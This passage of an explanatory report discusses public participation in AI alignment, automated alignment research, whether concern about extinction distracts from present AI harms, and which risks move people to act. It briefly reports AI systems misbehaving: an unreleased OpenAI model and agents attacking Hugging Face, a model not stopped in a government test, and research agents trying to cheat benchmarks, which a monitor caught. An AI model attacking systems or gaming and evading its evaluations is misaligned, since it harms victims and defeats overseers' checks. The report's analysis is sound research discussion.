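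The model with the public constitution showed less bias than the other across nine social dimensions, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. So public input changed the model without making it measurably worse. The experiment cannot show that a particular principle produced a particular behaviour, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any specific principle.

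OpenAI gave the public an advisory role in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explain their choices. One of the company's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

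Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data and not from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with software and partly by having a researcher read the answers. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants wanted a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the software had missed. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

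People without technical training made real contributions to both projects. The nurse could have taken part in either, and her vote would have counted as much as an engineer's. But both projects deal with what a model should aim at, while the main worry about a superintelligence is that it will not do what anybody tells it. A constitution with broader public support might not have stopped Mythos 5 in the British government test.

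### Finding and reporting faults

People outside the field can also find failures in AI systems. At public testing events, such as the one at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, visitors try to make chatbots break their own rules. Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, and anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database.

The public's main advantage in finding chatbot faults is the number of conversations it has. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a company that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. Ten million ordinary conversations would produce about ten cases. Users may also know something that testers don't, as when a nurse recognizes that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose.

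Such reports could fill a gap that Chen and colleagues describe. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Researchers can learn from a user's report that a new benchmark is needed, but building one takes a lot of work. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used averaged around 200 test examples each, and they inspected samples of the questions and answers by hand before accepting any of them. A researcher who receives the nurse's report has to reproduce the fault, write many variations of it and find a reliable way to mark the answers.

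User reports work best for faults that a user can see. If a model successfully deceives someone, that person will not report it. Many of the most worrying failures happen where the public has no access, as with the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders heard about that attack because it had a victim. Even a long list of reports is not evidence that any company fixed the faults.

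### What automation does to the premise

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, people's training may matter less. Chen and colleagues tested part of this idea in August 2026. They worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and used Anthropic's models, so the company has a commercial interest in the result.

A research team gave AI agents ten faults in AI models to repair, including sycophancy, deception and inventing unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a small model for about half an hour at a time and shared their scores. For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. The human ideas covered seven of the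 ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took the agents an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the humans could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compares the best method from each side, and the agents' was only 20% better. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better.

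Another part of the study avoids some of these problems. The team started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which the agents could revise freely. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so guidance from experienced researchers made no clear difference on these research problems.

That makes a Foldit for alignment less promising. An automatic score would let amateurs take part, but it also lets AI agents search for solutions. By the study's figures, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid its human researchers. Amateurs might still find something the agents miss, but they would be competing with agents that can run around the clock at that price.

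The same technology could make alignment research easier to enter. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents, so in principle someone with limited programming skill could start a project of her own. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the computer that trains the model. She would have difficulty knowing whether to believe the result, because someone would still need training to notice if the agents had cheated. A monitoring system caught attempts to cheat in 39 of the study's 1,601 methods, and most of these were reruns of the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the tests.

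Chen and colleagues say little about faults that no benchmark measures. They suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and humans refine what the agents find. The nurse is unlikely to improve on the agents' methods if experienced researchers could not. She can still report a fault that no benchmark covers, and the agents can't work on that fault until someone reports it and builds a test for it.

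## Whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against harms from existing AI, believes that campaigning about extinction makes present harms worse. In October 2023 she argued that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". That June, *Nature* had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, in an editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In medical ethics, a version of this argument is that headlines about extinction also draw attention away from existential risks unrelated to AI and from the question of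 who will share in AI's benefits.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects from the press several reasons critics give for thinking that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms. They say that talk of all-powerful machines attracts investment, makes technology executives the obvious experts, and lets companies look responsible without fixing their current products. The strongest version of the claim is consistent with everyone still caring about bias. A legislature could spend a whole session on superintelligence even if every member sincerely objected to unfair software.

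The claim is easier to test in three parts:

- **Concern:** people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Attention:** the media, the public and politicians spend less time on present harms.
- **Resources:** less money and legislative time go to present harms.

Buolamwini's version is mainly about resources, but the best evidence is about concern.

### What five headlines did to people's concern

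*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present problems and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

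Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first study asked how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up likelihood and seriousness, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study asked all three questions.

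The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The adjusted figures allow for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
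|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
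| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction. If that worry had displaced concern about present harms, the last seven figures should be negative. Six are positive, although only one of the six is statistically significant.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual significance threshold after adjustment. A fall like this would fit the distraction claim. But when more people answered the same question in the third study, there was a small rise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely in that sample. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one drawn at random. It had no British participants,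 though, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible.

In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated both kinds of harm about equally serious if they occurred.

This kind of experiment has limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas real news coverage goes on for months. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public argument about extinction, so any change from that year would not appear as a difference between the groups. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and the samples were balanced only for gender and ideology.

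The most important limit is that people can rate risks without choosing between them. Someone can give both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but an editor can't put both at the top of the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. A review from September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether concern about extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

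### The pandemic as a test of limited worry

Psychologists had reason to expect the opposite result because of the *finite pool of worry* hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. The idea began as an explanation of why concern about the environment rises and falls. It gained support after the 2008 recession, when economic trouble seemed to displace concern about climate change and people expressed more doubt that the problem was real or severe.

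The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change is did not change significantly on three of four measures. The rating of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

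People talked about climate change much less early in the Covid pandemic. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of British tweets with a location in the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064% from March to August 2020. The fall was steeper on Facebook in the United States, where Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that people shared 80% less climate content as Covid spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires.

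Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in data from the United States, Italy and China. As Covid took up more attention, climate change received less, but people worried about it no less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed.

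Covid killed people and closed schools, yet it barely reduced worry about the climate. It would be surprising if talk about a hypothetical superintelligence did more to reduce worry about unfair software. The findings on attention give the distraction claim more support, because they show that a dominant subject can reduce discussion of another even when people's views on the second subject don't change.

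However, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the same research, found that as Covid took up more of Twitter and the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose. People talked more about subjects they connected with the pandemic. Whether concern about extinction takes attention from bias may therefore depend on whether the public sees them as parts of one subject, as it did Covid and unemployment, or as separate subjects.

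### Attention to AI since 2023

Interest in extinction from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, when the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement came out. Later that year Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, checked whether interest in present harms had fallen. He compared Google searches, policy, funding and the number of people following well-known critics on Twitter, and looked for parallels in environmentalism.

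He first compared searches in the months after the surge with searches between ChatGPT's launch and the surge. He then used data from January 2022 on to estimate how searches about extinction affected searches about other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. Both results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary.

| Search topic | Change after the surge | Estimated effect of one standard deviation more interest in extinction |
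|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | +1.0 | −0.1 (95% interval: −0.24 to −0.02) |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.5 | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) |
| Copyright | +1.3 | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −0.5 | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) |

Searches for most of these topics rose, which is hard to reconcile with a large distraction effect. But they might have risen more without the talk of extinction, and the last column is an attempt to test this. Grunewald named copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion that interest in extinction had not reduced interest in present harms. The interval for AI ethics also lies entirely below zero, so AI ethics looks like a second exception, though a small one.

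He himself called this evidence weak. The estimate is valid only if nothing besides general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, and a scandal or a new product could easily have affected both. It also covers only the first months after the surge, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Extinction has not taken over the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares the AI risks that news outlets in six regions covered. Existential threats had their largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. In one region, societal risks featured in 50.9% of the coverage and existential risks in 6.7%. In the United States, system safety was among the less covered categories, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). These figures are a snapshot, so they can't show whether extinction has displaced other topics, and even a small share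 of coverage might influence politicians if it reached the right ones.

### Whether companies and politicians use extinction to change the subject

Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction claim into a formal argument. Its two premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

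| Alleged effect | Their answer | A weakness in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Nobody has separated the two causes |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask for self-regulation | They have money and power, and executives dominate debates in other industries too | This does not show whether talk of extinction adds to their influence |
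| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Evidence is limited; Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its Gemini model unacceptable | A company can apologise for one product and still prefer to discuss the future |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | A veto does not give back the time that legislators spent on the bill |

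Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported. That seems fair, but their evidence does not refute the claim, since much of it consists of single examples. They also rely on Grunewald for evidence on searches, policy and funding, so the two works are not independent. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

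They concede that some distraction is possible when two views of the risk call for different work. Someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about a takeover might think this would achieve nothing.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype, once made the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In his view, campaigners on the two sides had repeatedly benefited from each other since President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

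### When two worries compete

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that people should worry about the harm AI was already doing and not about superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that people rarely argue this way about anything else. Hardly anyone says that fear of nuclear war distracts from the civil war in Ethiopia, or that we should stop worrying about police brutality and worry about police faking evidence instead. Concern about either kind of police misconduct makes people more receptive to concern about the other, because both cast doubt on the police.

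Alexander borrows the terms *complements* and *substitutes* from economics. Two concerns are complements if worrying more about one makes people worry more about the other, and substitutes if it makes them worry less. He finds it implausible that near-term and long-term AI risk would be almost the only substitutes in public debate. Intuitively, they seem to be complements, because someone who learns of a new reason to fear a technology seldom becomes more relaxed about the old ones, and both concerns encourage distrust of the same companies.

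His readers at Astral Codex Ten found counterexamples. One remembered articles from early 2020 that told people to worry about the flu instead of a new disease that had infected only a few thousand. People do argue this way, then, and the advice can turn out to be badly wrong. Another reader suggested that superintelligence sounds so silly that it discredits all concern about AI. If so, the two concerns would be substitutes even with unlimited attention, because one would damage the other's credibility.

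A third reader pointed out that some worry really is zero-sum. A minute that the US Senate spends debating one bill is a minute it can't spend on another. This is the best ground for the distraction claim, but a fixed total is not enough to establish it. Suppose a legislative committee holds 40 hearings a year, four of them on present harms from AI, and then decides to hold two on extinction. These invented figures show three ways to make room:

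| | Present AI harms | Extinction by AI | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 0 | 36 |
| The committee gives AI a fixed share | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Other subjects make room | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Alarm increases interest in AI generally | 6 | 2 | 32 |

The committee holds 40 hearings in every case. Present harms lose hearings only if the committee gives AI a fixed number of them. If hearings on extinction replace hearings on other subjects, a subject such as housing or the climate loses instead. That is closer to what Richards and colleagues warned of, that concern about extinction by AI would distract from problems outside AI. If alarm about extinction increases interest in AI generally, present harms gain hearings. That would match the pandemic, when unemployment got more attention and terrorism got less.

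### Money and legislative time

Nobody seems to have counted legislative hearings or debating hours by type of AI risk before and after 2023, so there is no direct evidence on which of these cases is typical. There are only a few examples. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference, but introducing a bill takes almost no debating time.

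The clearest sign that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms is the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but otherwise the agenda is the distraction that Buolamwini described.

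Grunewald's figures on money are a little better. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms, without giving a deadline.

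The list is short and partly discouraging, since it shows a $1 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation to the same institute in 2021 and none in 2023. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of the 2023 grants may have been decided before the surge. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given if the public had never heard of superintelligence. The figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible but don't rule out a slow decline.

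Alexander argued in 2021 that money would not move between the two causes. Donors who cared about existential risk, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, paid for work on long-term AI risk. If they gave up on AI, they would probably turn to nuclear war or pandemics, not algorithmic bias. This argument is convincing for donors of that kind, but much less so for a government agency or a foundation with a fixed budget for "AI safety" or "AI and society", where a grant for one sort of work leaves less for the other. Alexander himself gives the comparison of a body with money earmarked for disability, which has to choose between research on cures and support for disabled people.

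If a nurse has one free hour, any time she spends on a letter about extinction is time she can't spend on a complaint about her hospital's software. But a comparison of what the letter and the complaint would each achieve already accounts for this, so adding distraction as a separate harm would count the same loss twice.

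## Which AI risks move people to act

Worry alone often doesn't move people to act. Majorities worry about AI and want stronger rules, but few people join a campaign or put pressure on a politician. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls this the "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

### Worried, but about other things first

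British polls from the past year found plenty of concern about AI. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) draws on surveys of the public, young people, students and employers from April 2026. One in five respondents, and one in three university students, expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*. The previous winter, DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that 74% of respondents were concerned that AI might give them inaccurate information. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation. It also claims that views on AI increasingly shape how people vote, though a single survey cannot show a trend.

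These answers don't show AI's *salience*, the political science term for how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy organisation. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI may well rank higher now, because the survey took place a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

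Google searches show a similar pattern for extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people had ever searched for "AI extinction", even around the Center for AI Safety's statement and Britain's AI summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. However, searches rise with news coverage, and searching for a topic is much weaker evidence of willingness to act than signing a petition.

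Some of the evidence for a gap between belief and worry is weaker than it looks. *Effective AI Outreach* calls two results from a 2023 American survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, "quite striking when juxtaposed": 22% of people thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The other 28% worried at least a fair amount and could include everyone in the 22%, so the two figures don't by themselves show a gap.

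### Has fear of losing control fallen?

Two incompatible claims about the trend both cite Seismic. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. According to another account of the same research, concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

Measuring a trend requires asking comparable people the same question at least twice. Seismic's survey ran once, in June 2025, so it can't have measured a two-year fall by itself. The 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll with different questions or a different sample. But the "steady" 60% has the same weakness, because Trippenbach and colleagues get it by comparing Seismic's survey with a British government survey from 2023.

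Neither claim establishes whether concern was rising or falling. The share of people who were concerned in mid-2025 ranged from 36% to 60%, probably because the polls asked different questions.

### What people say would move them

*Mobilisation* is the step from concern to action, and researchers have begun to test which messages produce it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

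In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. Participants therefore had to choose between messages, whereas those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated each risk separately.

Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so the exact wording mattered less. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last. (Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it came last in every demographic group. Their own breakdown puts it fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.)

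An important limit of the method is that nobody signed anything. It shows which messages people prefer, but a nurse who always picks jobs over extinction might sign neither petition. The ranking would be the same whether a message about jobs would get 50% of people to sign or 5%.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. People disliked it so much that it pulled the theme's average below zero; without it, the average was zero. A few badly written sentences about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. The four authors work for Seismic, a communications agency and a think tank, so they were testing a strategy that organisations like theirs might use, but they take extinction seriously and had no obvious reason to want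 those messages to fail.

Social Change Lab's trial, published in March 2026, has a stronger design. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. It registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

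Those scores come from a second-hand summary that doesn't explain how the index works. The top theme scores exactly 100, so the other scores are probably relative to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. If Social Change Lab kept the eight groups of participants in the original proposal, each group had about 430 people. That is enough to detect the difference between extinction and the environment, but perhaps not between themes with similar scores.

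### What people do

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, offered people real petitions. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy, with no mention of extinction, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two.

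Participants could then say whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the three statements. At the end of the survey, they got a link to their chosen petition on Change.org. Almost 43% (about 4,900 people) said they would sign, but about 3% (about 340) did.

Inconvenience explains part of that drop. Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the link next to the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so people had to wait until the end of the survey, go to another website and sign publicly. Campaigners face the same obstacles, though, so the 3% is probably a better guide to a real campaign than the 43%.

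The statements changed people's opinions more than their willingness to act. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who read each statement and the control group.

| Statement | Thinks politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

After the balanced statement, more people wanted politicians to intervene but fewer were willing to sign a petition asking for it. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention even more and had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.7 to +3.3 points for its effect on willingness to sign, so a large increase is unlikely.

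This may be because every statement ended with the politician promising suitable policies, which gave participants less reason to sign. The experiment can't test this, because no statement came without a promise. It also can't show which statement produced the real signatures, since the researchers couldn't link names on Change.org to survey answers. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

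In Social Change Lab's British trial, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, more than eight times the share in Battiston's study. The country, date and petition all differed, and the British participants had spent time reading about specific harms. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. But the gap between the two studies is far larger than the effect of any statement Battiston tested, which suggests that how and when a campaign asks for a signature may matter as much as what it says about AI.

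### The trouble with jobs

In both studies that tested extinction, it moved people to act less than any other risk tested. The two studies had different results for jobs, and polls on concern would not have been a very good guide to either result.

| Theme | Share concerned (Seismic, 2025) | Rank in the American test | Score in the British trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | No figure | Not tested | 100 |
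| Jobs | 57% | First of six | 58 |
| Children | No figure for the whole public | Second of six | Not tested |
| Relationships | 60% | Not tested | 38 |
| Loss of control or extinction | 36% or about 60% | Last of six | 14 |

Slightly more people worry about AI's effect on relationships than about its effect on jobs, but in the British trial, relationships did worse than jobs at getting people to act. Polls of public concern are therefore a poor guide to which risks will do so.

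The studies disagree partly because they tested different sets of messages. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a message about the environment, which might have beaten the one about jobs. Environmental harm from AI is often local, and people can fight a nearby data centre, as they are doing in many American towns, more easily than a change in the labour market.

The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues held suggest another reason. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. That would explain why the gloomy message about jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested changed opinions but didn't get more people to sign. The message may also have added little to what participants already believed, because 66% of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

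Older people may be an exception. Battiston's pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among participants over 65. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that the over-65s responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and they suspect that grandparents are worried about the next generation. Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, so their result could be due to chance, but it is worth following up because a second study, using different methods, also found a strong response in this age group.

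### Why messages about extinction might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. According to *terror management theory*, reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the message away. The second explanation is *exponential growth bias*. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but most people guess much less, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic to them. The third is the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember and engage with what they can relate to their own lives. A parent can more easily imagine a child confiding in a chatbot than a machine takeover, which nobody has experienced.

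They borrowed these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas hold for AI. Some of the ideas are more convincing than others.

The stories about teenage suicides attracted enormous interest, which suggests that reminders of death don't drive people away. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a test of several stories about AI harm, most of them from real news reports. The most compelling was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So people will engage with a deadly future risk if they can picture one person it happens to. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also made people more worried about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that people simply reject the message.

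The self-reference effect fits these results better, and it also fits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues respond to this apparent counterexample by saying that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War or had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is reasonable, but it means the obstacle is people's lack of experience, which can change.

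Another, much simpler explanation is that most people don't think extinction by AI is likely. They could turn down a petition about it for that reason alone, without any psychological bias. The message tests record only whether people find a message compelling, so they can't distinguish one that is too frightening from one that is hard to believe. The difference matters to campaigners because better evidence might persuade a sceptic but would only drive away someone who is avoiding the thought of death.

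The events of 2026 might help to separate the two. Participants in all three studies answered before the summer's break-ins, when most people knew loss of control only from films. It now has real victims, but few people will identify with a software platform, and making a risk feel close doesn't guarantee that people will act. Researchers have spent years trying to make climate change feel closer by stressing local or immediate effects, with highly inconsistent results.

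### Should people who fear extinction campaign on jobs and children?

These results suggest that people who fear extinction could campaign on harms that move the public, then use the pressure to win rules that also cover superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this. Their example is the anger over chatbots and suicide, which could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with such powers could later use them on far more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmentalism, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They admit that the move to broader rules isn't automatic, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

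People with quite different priorities give similar advice. The campaigners in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* are mainly concerned with the power of technology companies, and they want the public to see AI as something that affects "people's material lives". They can give this advice honestly because these are the harms they care about most.

It does raise one for people whose main fear is extinction. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the strategy. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons:

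- People are good at noticing when someone isn't saying what they really think.
- Frankness works. Elected officials have responded better to direct talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes.
- Rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people from familiar problems to the unfamiliar one.

The claim about frankness rests on his own conversations. At one dinner, people brought up AI-assisted terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of a superintelligence within three years. Such stories are good evidence that some politicians will listen, but weak evidence about politicians in general, since those who come to a dinner to discuss AI are probably more interested than most. They also don't contradict the message tests, which are about the general public. A campaigner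 could talk frankly about extinction to a member of Congress and talk about chatbots to parents, as long as she would be happy for each to hear what she told the other.

That condition addresses much of the worry about honesty. Soares agrees that job loss and bioterrorism are real problems, so someone who campaigns on them isn't lying. The campaign becomes dishonest if its organisers hide why they are running it, and a journalist who exposed this could do it great damage. Researchers could easily test whether the public would mind by showing two groups the same child-safety petition and telling one of them that the organisers mainly fear extinction. None of the three studies did this.

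The third objection is the most serious, because the strategy depends on pressure carrying over from one kind of harm to another. As a rough calculation, suppose that Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the number of people each theme would move, which nobody has shown. A campaign on jobs would then mobilise about four times as many people as a campaign on extinction (their index scores are 58 and 14). It would do more to reduce extinction risk than the extinction campaign only if at least about a quarter of its pressure went towards supporting rules for the most powerful models. An environmental campaign would need about 14%.

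There is little evidence on whether such a share is realistic. Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over particular AI harms had stayed "disparate and localized". One of its examples is Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Activists rallied around his case, but no movement about AI as a whole grew out of it.

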